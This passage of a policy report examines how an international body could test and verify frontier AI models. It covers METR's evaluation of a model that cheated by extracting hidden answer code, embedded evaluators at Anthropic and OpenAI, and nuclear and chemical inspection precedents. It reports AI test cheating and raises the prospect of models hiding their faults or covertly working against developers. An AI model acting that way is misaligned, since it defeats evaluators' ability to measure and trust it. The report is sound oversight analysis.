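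The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depended on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
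| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense if the question is whether the model can do the work properly. But finding a way into hidden files also takes skill, so this method may understate what the model can do when nothing makes it follow the rules. Counting cheating as success may overstate the model's ability, because copying the answer to a long task doesn't show that the model could have solved it. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

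Suppose a treaty prohibited the release of any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. Sol would pass under the first scoring method and fail under the other two. More access wouldn't settle which result should count, since METR could already see what the model had done. Someone has to decide what the time horizon measurement is for, preferably before the test, because afterwards each side will know which method favours it.

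METR didn't rely on any of the three estimates. It used the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. This is a reasonable judgement by experienced people, but it rests partly on the developer's own figures. METR also found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. If a later model showed far fewer faults, a UN official with a checklist would probably record an improvement, but METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to hide its faults.

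In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that models' abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

### Evaluators inside the developers

METR and the developers have concluded that answering some questions requires a tester inside the firm. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring in "embedded" evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. These evaluators can observe a model during training and talk to the people who build it.

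On 18 September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic admitted in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet existed for access or reporting. It then announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's.

Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question these redactions without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit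 reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs approval to publish.

These terms are better than those the developers first sought. Reuters reports that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic says this doesn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI says it wasn't seeking approval rights over full reports.

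A METR report on Anthropic from 5 November shows how redaction still limits outside checking. METR had begun this work before the embedded programme, with access to internal data and interviews with staff. It concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. McCandlish's concern is legitimate, but other governments now have to take an important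 conclusion largely on trust.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and error. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The evaluators get whatever internal resources their project needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that access limited to particular projects falls short of Altman's promise. He seems right on the published terms, although OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase.

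Financial ties between evaluators and firms are another concern. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the firms they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and that Anthropic will also pay for Accenture's evaluation work. METR has no such business at stake, but it could still lose its access.

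An international body is unlikely to be able to place its own staff inside Anthropic or OpenAI soon. It could instead ask the evaluators already embedded there to answer the same published questions about every developer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* offers a template, because it assesses companies instead of single releases and METR designed it to be repeated regularly. Regular assessments also cover models that a firm only uses internally. Comparing firms may become harder, however, because the developers have discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An international body might then need separate teams that couldn't tell each other what they had seen.

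### Tests that several countries can share

National AI institutes have some experience of testing together. In late 2024 the US and British institutes jointly tested two closed models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, before their release. A wider network, whose founding members included Japan, Kenya and Singapore but not China, began joint exercises at about the same time. It started with Meta's Llama 3.1 and later tested models from Mistral and Google in ten languages. The members learned that small differences in method could change the results, which matters for any treaty that would require testing.

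The models in those wider exercises had downloadable weights, so members could test them without a developer's permission. Only two governments took part in the tests of unreleased closed models. A UN body would find it much easier to join tests of downloadable models, especially after the US government held models back even from Britain.

The UN could also test open-weight models on its own. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte of memory. A server with eight 141-gigabyte chips could just hold it, and a second server would leave memory for running tests. The UN could rent this equipment and then fine-tune the model and inspect its internals, with no firm able to withdraw access. National bodies already test open-weight models from rival countries. In 2025 the US institute, CAISI, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer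 DeepSeek. China had reason to distrust that evaluation, but might find it harder to dismiss the same result from a team that included Chinese testers.

A UN team might be better than most at some of this work. The Panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, and that safeguards may not suit local patterns of misuse. Its example is a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages. A team recruited from many countries could build tests for such cases, which developers in San Francisco have little reason to prioritise.

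The UN can download an open-weight model only when everyone else can, and nobody can recall the copies. It can use its test results to warn governments and hospitals, but not to prevent the release. Testers should also assume that criminals will remove the safeguards, and measure what the model does after it has been fine-tuned for harmful use. Testing open-weight models is good practice for a new team, but the team can't infer from the results what a stronger closed model would do.

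### Signing off a model under the 10^26 rule

The invented rule requires a test before release but sets no pass mark. Suppose states add one, so that a model passes only if it attacks systems outside its task in fewer than 1% of simulated runs.

To be 95% confident that a model attacks in fewer than 1% of runs, testers need about 300 runs without an attack, or roughly 475 in total if they see one. A hundred clean runs wouldn't be enough, because a model with a true attack rate of 2% would still get through them about 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰). A model that attacked in 0.9% of runs would meet the standard but probably not its intent, since an agent handling a million tasks a day at that rate would attack 9,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the simulations resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave differently in them. Repeating the same test can't confirm either assumption.

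The testers would need the exact version due for release, both with and without its safeguards, and the tools that customers will get. They would also need to fine-tune it, compare their findings with the developer's internal results, and disclose what they could not examine. Twenty business days of testing would add a noticeable four-week delay after a 96-day training run. Developers save intermediate versions, called checkpoints, during training, so testers could start earlier by using one from around day 70 to build and fix their tasks. They would still have to repeat the important tests on the finished model, because it can change considerably in the last weeks of training.

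With all of this, the testers could sign a limited statement that the model met the standard under specified conditions and with a specified amount of effort, but they couldn't certify that it was safe. They might also be unable to reach any conclusion, as METR was with Sol's time horizon, so the rule would have to cover that case. If the rule allowed release after an inconclusive test, developers would gain by giving testers poor access and little time. If it blocked release, testers from a rival state could delay a model indefinitely by asking for more evidence.

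A workable rule could depend on why the tests were inconclusive. If the developer withheld something the testers had requested within the agreed scope, the release would wait until the developer provided it. If the testers had full access but the science was too limited to give a clear answer, the home state would decide whether to allow the release, and the testers would publish their doubts before the model came out.

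## How nuclear, chemical and other inspectors work when states hold the facts

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gets most of its information about nuclear material from the governments it inspects. They report how much uranium and plutonium they have, and inspectors look for signs that the figures are wrong. A government can lie, delay or refuse entry, much as an AI developer can. The IAEA has worked on this problem since 1957 through nuclear safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection. The bodies that deal with chemical weapons, biological weapons, aviation and climate science work differently, and some have far less power.

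### From declaration to referral

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges every party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. The state first sends the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a declaration of its material and facilities. Plant operators measure the material and report to a national authority, which reports to the IAEA, so two interested parties have handled the figures before an inspector sees them. The IAEA acknowledges in *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) that its effectiveness depends largely on these national systems. In the year to June 2025, it trained more than 350 experts from 147 states, partly to improve the systems.

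The next step, material accounting, resembles checking a bank account. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of material, receives 200 kg and ships out 150 kg. It should then have 550 kg. If the operator finds only 547 kg, the other 3 kg may be stuck in the pipes, may never have existed because of a measurement error, or may have been diverted to make weapons.

Inspectors visit the plant to count containers, weigh some of them and measure their radiation. Between visits, the agency relies on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, used nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals. The work covered more than 1,400 sites, an average of about two visits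 each, but the agency concentrates on those where a state could obtain weapons material fastest.

States can also object to individual inspectors. In 2023 Iran barred several of the International Atomic Energy Agency's most experienced specialists in uranium enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, an isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

Inspectors sample nuclear material to check whether its composition matches the declaration. They also take environmental samples by wiping surfaces with cotton cloths, which specialists examine for microscopic particles. A few particles can reveal that someone handled uranium in a supposedly ordinary warehouse. The agency has its own laboratory near Vienna but also uses 26 qualified laboratories in member states, including China, Russia and the United States. It regularly compares the laboratories' results, which makes it harder for one government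 to influence a finding unnoticed.

The agency also acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025. These can show a new building or trucks leaving a site, but not what is inside them. Trade records may show that a state has bought equipment it didn't declare.

Governments also supply intelligence, which inspectors can check for themselves. In September 2018 Israel's prime minister publicly named a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, as a secret nuclear store. IAEA inspectors took samples there the following year and found uranium particles, so the finding rested on the agency's own evidence. In 2003 the IAEA examined documents the United States had passed on about an alleged Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger, and found that they were forgeries.

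Each year the IAEA decides what it can conclude about each state's nuclear material. In its results for 2025, reported by El Balad, it concluded that all nuclear material in 75 states remained in peaceful use. For another 95 states, it could conclude this only about declared material. It reached no conclusion for 11 states with little or no declared nuclear activity, because an outdated form of agreement suspends most of its checks there.

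If a state breaks its agreement, the agency's 35-member Board of Governors can find it in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council. The Council may then impose sanctions, unless a permanent member vetoes them.

### The significant quantity

Inspectors can't investigate every missing gram, so the IAEA has defined a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This amount allows for losses during manufacture. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* reproduces the official values, including 8 kg for plutonium. The threshold is 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), and 75 kg of uranium-235 for less enriched uranium, because a state would have to enrich it further.

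The IAEA estimated that in June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. At 60%, that contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. This figure is the basis for press reports that Iran had enough uranium for ten weapons if it enriched the material further.

The agency also sets itself deadlines. It aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, as it reminded Iran (IAEA, 2025). In setting such deadlines, it cautiously assumes that the state already has secret conversion plants and has tested every other part of the bomb, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Even so, a month may be too long, because the agency estimates that a state could turn uranium or plutonium metal into weapon components in seven to ten days.

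Measurement error is another difficulty at large plants. In a hypothetical plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a typical error of 1% would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so someone could take enough for a bomb without the annual accounts looking unusual. If the operator closed the accounts every month, the error would fall to about 7 kg a month, which is still nearly one significant quantity. Cameras and seals are therefore as important as the accounts at such plants.

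The method is possible because inspectors can count nuclear material. A kilogram of plutonium that leaves one room must be somewhere else, and nobody can duplicate it. It gives off radiation that instruments can detect, and a state needs large, distinctive facilities to make it. Model weights have none of these properties, and a thief can copy them without changing the original.

### Iraq before and after 1991

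Inspectors can count only the material they know about. In the 1980s IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year and found its declared material in place, while Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The inspectors could routinely visit only agreed points where declared material was supposed to be, and nobody had given them a reason to ask for wider access. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), written for the US Congress, notes that the aftermath of the 1991 Gulf War exposed the limits of the whole safeguards system.

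After Iraq's defeat, the Security Council required it to open any site to the IAEA and to a new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, which handled biological weapons, chemical weapons and missiles. In June 1991 inspectors photographed enrichment equipment on trucks leaving a military base, while Iraqi guards fired into the air. Over the next few years the IAEA uncovered and dismantled the nuclear programme it had missed.

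Iraq continued to deny that it had made biological weapons, so UNSCOM collected records from Iraq's foreign suppliers. The records showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of nutrient medium for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use, and Iraq couldn't account for about 17 tonnes of it. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. A month later the official who had run its weapons programmes defected to Jordan, and Iraq admitted that it had also put the agents into weapons.

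UNSCOM had more legal power than almost any other inspectorate, but it relied on governments for reconnaissance aircraft and intelligence. Its inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before US and British air strikes, and never returned. The spying scandal described earlier broke weeks after they left.

UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, began inspections in November 2002, when Iraq was threatened with invasion. In less than four months it carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. Neither UNMOVIC nor the IAEA found evidence that Iraq had revived its banned programmes, though both still had unanswered questions when they withdrew in March 2003. The United States and Britain invaded anyway. A US-led search later found no stockpiles of banned weapons, so the UN inspectors had come much closer to the truth than the governments with the largest intelligence services.

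The IAEA's member states responded to the 1991 failure with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose standard text they approved in 1997. States that adopt it declare more, including uranium mines, nuclear research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually on 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples there. The protocol gives the agency a much better chance of finding a secret programme, and only where a state has adopted it will the agency conclude that all of the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use.

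States can still decline to adopt the protocol. In June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had it in force. A state planning a secret programme has a reason not to adopt it, although most of the 47 states without it in force have little nuclear industry.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran applied the Additional Protocol for some years but stopped in February 2021. By then inspectors had found unexplained traces of uranium. The IAEA's May 2025 report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, described three undeclared locations as part of a structured nuclear programme that had lasted until the early 2000s. Iran had not provided a technically credible explanation for the traces.

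The IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States did the same on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety, and Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran declared the agreement void in November, according to the IAEA report that the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian.

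Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and inspectors planned to see it the next day, but the attacks stopped the visit. As of November 2026, the agency still didn't know the plant's exact location or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

For a while, inspectors could still visit sites in Iran that the 2025 attacks had not damaged. Since a second war began in February 2026, they have had almost no access apart from a visit to the Bushehr power plant in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi said in November that the agency had been unable to track Iran's enriched uranium continuously for about 18 months, Asharq Al-Awsat reports. The agency gives itself one month to detect a diversion of the most sensitive part of that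 stockpile.

The agency still knows roughly what Iran had before the attacks, and it believes that more than 200 kg of the uranium enriched to 60% remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. In October Grossi said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged facilities, but moving 200 kg of uranium wouldn't require any building work. The IAEA can't rule out that Iran has diverted material, but that isn't evidence that it has.

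Iran's envoy to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, says that safe access to the bombed sites is "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). His argument carries some weight, since the IAEA itself calls the situation unprecedented, but it doesn't explain why Iran has failed to send even written reports on the nuclear material. Iran has also set the political condition that the war must permanently end before it admits inspectors to damaged sites. The attacks may harm safeguards elsewhere too, because a government that expects to be bombed may now worry that an accurate declaration would help its enemies choose targets.

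On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. The decision had taken 15 months, and ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) counts three postponements. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, quoted in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), called the referral "an exercise in futility". When the board last reported Iran, in 2006, the Council responded with binding demands and later sanctions. This time Russia and China voted against the referral, and both can veto any Council measure.

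Inspectors can regain access when a government changes. For more than a decade, Syria avoided the IAEA's questions about a suspected reactor that Israel had bombed in 2007. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new authorities began to cooperate. In August 2026 they agreed with the agency on practical steps to resolve the remaining issues (Hadawe, 2026, *Syria, IAEA agree on steps to resolve outstanding safeguards issues*).

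### Chemical plants and trade secrets

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has more experience inspecting private companies than any other disarmament body. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires states to declare plants that handle more than set amounts of certain chemicals. A company reports to its national authority, which reports to the OPCW. Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year, including at plants in the United States and China.

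For most commercial plants, the state gets five days' notice and the inspection lasts no more than 24 hours. Inspectors compare equipment and records with the declaration and check for signs of undeclared production. No state has to accept more than 20 inspections a year in the two least sensitive categories of plant, even if it has more than a thousand such plants. The cap reassures industry, but it means many sites in a large country will go decades without a visit.

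The chemical industry helped shape these rules and took part in trial inspections before governments signed the treaty. Its main concern was protecting trade secrets. Under a practice called managed access, a company can cover equipment or keep inspectors out of certain areas, but it must offer them another way to answer their question. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements and leave many documents on site. When they analyse a sample, they can set the instrument's software to report only chemicals relevant to the treaty, so they learn whether a banned substance is present without learning how the company makes its product.

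The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on condition that no sample taken in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory. The condition weakens the evidence, because other governments would have to trust an American laboratory's analysis of an American sample.

The treaty also provides for challenge inspections, a far stronger power. A party that suspects another of cheating can request one at any location, declared or not. The suspected state can't refuse, and it may get only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. But once inspectors arrive, the state has up to 108 hours to let them inside the site, which may be long enough to move small quantities of material.

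No state has requested a challenge inspection, although several have publicly accused others of violations. An accuser may have to reveal how it obtained its intelligence. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim to have been cleared and may demand an inspection in return. The possibility of an inspection may still deter some cheating, but there is no good way to measure that.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of US military action after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and ingredients. International teams removed and destroyed them, a large achievement during a civil war. But Syria had not declared everything, and OPCW investigators later found that its air force had carried out several further chemical attacks. Inspectors could begin visiting the places Assad had concealed only after he fell,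 and they believe there may be more than 100.

### No inspectors for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it but went on to run the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of employees. Russia's president acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

From 1995 to 2001 governments negotiated a protocol that would have required declarations of certain laboratories, visits to check them and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the measures wouldn't catch a determined cheat and would expose biodefence work and pharmaceutical companies' secrets. The negotiators worked by consensus, so one government's refusal was enough to end the project.

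The first US argument was serious because a fermenter that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax, and someone with one vial of bacteria can grow a large amount within days. Biology has no equivalent of the 8 kg threshold for plutonium, so an inspector who found nothing would have learned little. Supporters replied that inspections would make a large programme harder to hide, even if they missed a small one. The Soviet case favours the supporters, since regular visits might well have made a programme of that size difficult to hide. The US position also left every other government without any inspections.

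In 2006 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention created an Implementation Support Unit in Geneva. It had three employees for most of its history, and in 2022 the parties agreed to add a fourth. The unit organises meetings and collects annual reports in which states describe their laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. Only about half of the parties submit a report, and the unit has no power to check whether the reports are true.

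### Auditing the regulator

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) leaves the inspection of aircraft and airlines to its member states, and since 1999 it has checked whether they do it properly. Its auditors examine a country's aviation laws, ask how many qualified inspectors the regulator employs and review its licences and records. They use the same list of questions everywhere and publish a score. If they find an immediate danger that the state fails to correct, ICAO publishes a "significant safety concern", which appears as a red flag on its website.

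ICAO can't ground an aircraft, but other governments act on its findings. In 2015 its auditors found that Thailand had not properly certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights, and the US regulator downgraded Thailand's safety rating. Thailand rebuilt its aviation authority, and in 2017 ICAO removed the red flag it had issued over the audit. Much of the audit's force came from the risk that Thai airlines would lose foreign routes.

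A good audit result is weak evidence that an individual product is safe. The US regulator had scored well above the world average in ICAO's audits when it approved Boeing's 737 MAX. It had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing, which played down a new flight-control system. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. ICAO's auditors had checked that the United States had a system for certifying aircraft, but not whether officials understood the 737 MAX.

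### Assessing what others have published

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) relies on hundreds of scientists, whom it does not pay, to assess published studies. It does no inspections or research of its own. Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which makes the summary hard for them to disown later but gives each a chance to soften the wording. The UN's AI Panel doesn't need such approval, so its scientists have more freedom but governments have less of a stake in the result.

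The IPCC does not need a right of access because climate scientists can measure temperature, sea level and carbon dioxide without the cooperation of oil companies, and anyone with the right instruments can repeat the measurements. The AI Panel has adopted much the same working method, but private firms own the most important evidence about AI.

The IPCC's best-known error was the claim in its 2007 report that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which it had taken from a campaign group's report rather than peer-reviewed research. Outside scientists were able to expose the mistake because they had the same evidence as the IPCC's authors. The IPCC then tightened its procedures.

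### The bodies compared

The staff and budget figures below are rounded and refer to recent years, except those for UNMOVIC, which date from 2002 and 2003.

| Body | Staff | Yearly budget | Source of information | Power to demand access | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA nuclear safeguards | About 900, including some 300 inspectors | Roughly €160 million, plus donations | State declarations, inspections, samples, satellites and intelligence | Strong at declared sites; wider under the Additional Protocol | Missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991 |
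| OPCW | About 500 | Roughly €85 million | State declarations, inspections and samples | Routine inspections; challenge inspections if a state asks | Syria kept and used undeclared weapons |
| UNMOVIC | About 100 inspectors in Iraq | 0.8% of Iraq's UN-supervised oil revenue | Iraqi declarations, inspections, suppliers and intelligence | Any site in Iraq | Could not finish before the 2003 invasion |
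| Biological Weapons Convention support unit | 4 | About $2 million, including meetings | Voluntary state reports | None | No means of checking compliance |
| ICAO | Several hundred, with a small audit team | Roughly C$120 million for the whole organisation | Regulators' records, interviews and visits | Audits under agreements with states | Good scores can hide poor certification of a product |
| IPCC | About a dozen, plus hundreds of outside authors | Under 10 million Swiss francs, from donations | Published research | None | The 2007 glacier error |

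### Are UN-type bodies inherently incapable?

Iraq offers an unusually good test of the criticism, sometimes made of international oversight bodies, that they are too slow, too political or too ignorant of the technology to inspect anything difficult. The IAEA worked there under two sets of rules. It missed a large weapons programme when it could visit only agreed points, then found and dismantled that programme once it could go anywhere. The IAEA was still the same kind of organisation after 1991, but states had given it more power and shared more intelligence with it, and Iraq's defeated government was in a poor position to resist.

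Most of the same governments belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention, but they gave the first about 500 staff and the second four. Political will can't explain the whole difference, because a ban on biological weapons is harder to verify. But the four staff in Geneva aren't at fault for failing to inspect laboratories, since no state has authorised them to enter one.

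A critic could reply that the lack of power is inherent, because powerful states will never give an international body real authority over them. Nuclear safeguards provide some support for this. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, let the IAEA inspect only facilities they select, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* explains.

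The chemical treaty is the best evidence against the critic. The United States and China both accept OPCW inspections of private plants, and in 2023 the United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons while OPCW inspectors watched. But neither country regarded chemical weapons as essential by the time it joined the treaty, whereas the US government plainly regards its lead in AI as essential. Past cases therefore give more reason to expect that inspectors would be capable than that the two governments would admit them.

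Inspection also requires money and trained staff. The OPCW costs roughly three or four times as much as the AI testing team of 40 described earlier, and IAEA safeguards cost at least five times as much. Even the IAEA has complained that its funding hasn't kept pace with demand. It also depends on member states for equipment, laboratories and the nuclear plants where its inspectors train. The inspectors' introductory course lasts six months, and only 11 new inspectors completed it in the year to June 2025. A similar AI body would need years to build up its staff after states approved it.

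Even a well-funded and experienced inspectorate can't force a state to let it in. North Korea expelled the IAEA's last inspectors in 2009. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025*, the agency's plans for that year include staying ready to return "if and when requested". In The Korea Times' *IAEA chief highlights verification role in potential US-Iran nuclear deal* (2026), IAEA chief Rafael Grossi said he will have to ask his board for permission to verify any nuclear deal between the United States and Iran. His inspectors will also need Iran to let them in.

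## Verifying compliance with an AI agreement

Testers learn only about the model that a developer gives them. To enforce the invented 10^26-operation rule, an overseer would also have to check three claims:

- The overseer knows of every chip cluster large enough to train such a model.
- Developers have declared all their large training runs and described them truthfully.
- Customers get the model that the testers saw.

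Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the problem in much the same way in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper for RAND, a US research institute. They conclude that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of checks. One layer uses security features inside the chips, two use devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues accept that cheats could probably evade the technical layers until research advances considerably.

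If three verification layers each missed 30% of violations and their failures were independent, only 2.7% of violations (0.3³) would escape all three. But an undeclared site would have no sensors on its chips and no inspectors, so several layers would fail there at once.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by readiness and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least ready. The readiness column below mostly follows these ratings.

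| Mechanism | What it can detect | Who must cooperate | Readiness | Who would probably run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Chips that leave the factory but never reach a declared site | Chip makers, buyers and their governments | Near-term | A UN body, using national data |
| Location checks by signal delay | Chips running far from their declared site | Chip makers and owners | Near-term | Chip makers and home states at first |
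| Site inspection | Missing or extra chips at a known site | Site owner and host state | Ready | A UN body or another state |
| Satellite images | Large undeclared sites | Nobody | Ready for sites above about 10 megawatts | A UN body or any state |
| Power records | Large, constant electricity use | Utilities and host state | Ready for rough checks | Host state |
| Workload sensors | Training at a site that declares other work | Site owner and host state | Early tests only | A UN body with staff on site |
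| Re-running declared training | False descriptions of a training run | Developer and home state | Needs research | A team that both sides trust |
| Hardware built into chips | Excess computing, or a switched model | Chip makers and every state that relies on them | Needs research | Several states jointly |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything that staff know | Staff, and a state that protects them | Ready | States, with a UN body receiving reports |

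### Why a fixed threshold loses force

In the earlier example, each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of the nominal speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days, and a site with 10,000 chips would need about 289 days.

If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a developer will need only a third of the operations to reach the same capability a year later. The smaller site would then need about 96 days and would use only 3.3 × 10^25 operations, well under the threshold. Its owner could train a model as capable as the ones the rule was written for and would have no duty to submit it for testing.

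Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. This is equivalent to an improvement of about 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3 times. After one year, the smaller site would need about 160 days at the slowest of these rates and about 55 days at the fastest. Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed in early 2025 that the improvement was about fourfold a year. Threefold is a reasonable working assumption, but the 2024 estimate uses models released up to 2023, before developers relied so heavily on reinforcement learning.

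A fixed threshold also catches more and more ordinary models, because developers keep using more compute. Ansari reports that the training compute of frontier models has doubled about every six months. After a few years, inspectors could be busy with routine commercial models while a dangerous model, trained more efficiently, stayed below the threshold.

States could lower the threshold, but with threefold annual progress it would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^25 operations within two years, and each reduction would cover more firms and smaller sites. Experts also disagree on where to start. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals for international agreements that would limit training, with thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

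Developers can also improve a model after its main training. According to Ansari, fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. Giving a model better tools or more time to reason can make it more capable with no further training. A count of operations is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, though it is useful for deciding which models to examine first.

### Tracking chips from the factory

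A registry would give each advanced chip an identity when it leaves the factory and record every later owner and location. Such a registry is practical because few companies can make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits.

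Taiwan, where TSMC does most of its manufacturing, isn't a member of the UN. This needn't prevent inspections of its chip factories, since the IAEA has inspected Taiwan's nuclear facilities for decades under special arrangements, but China would have a say in any inspections the UN ran there. China also makes its own AI chips, and only Beijing could make the factories that produce them report to a registry.

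Chips already in use are a bigger problem. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for. Someone with 1% of those million chips in one building could perform 10^26 operations in about 289 days. A new registry would start with this gap, which would shrink only as old chips wore out or became too slow to matter.

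Once a chip is in use, its owner can prove roughly where it is by having it answer a signal from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres from the server, because the signal had to travel both ways. This can show that a chip is in roughly the right region, but not which building it is in, and it doesn't work for chips that are packed away and not running.

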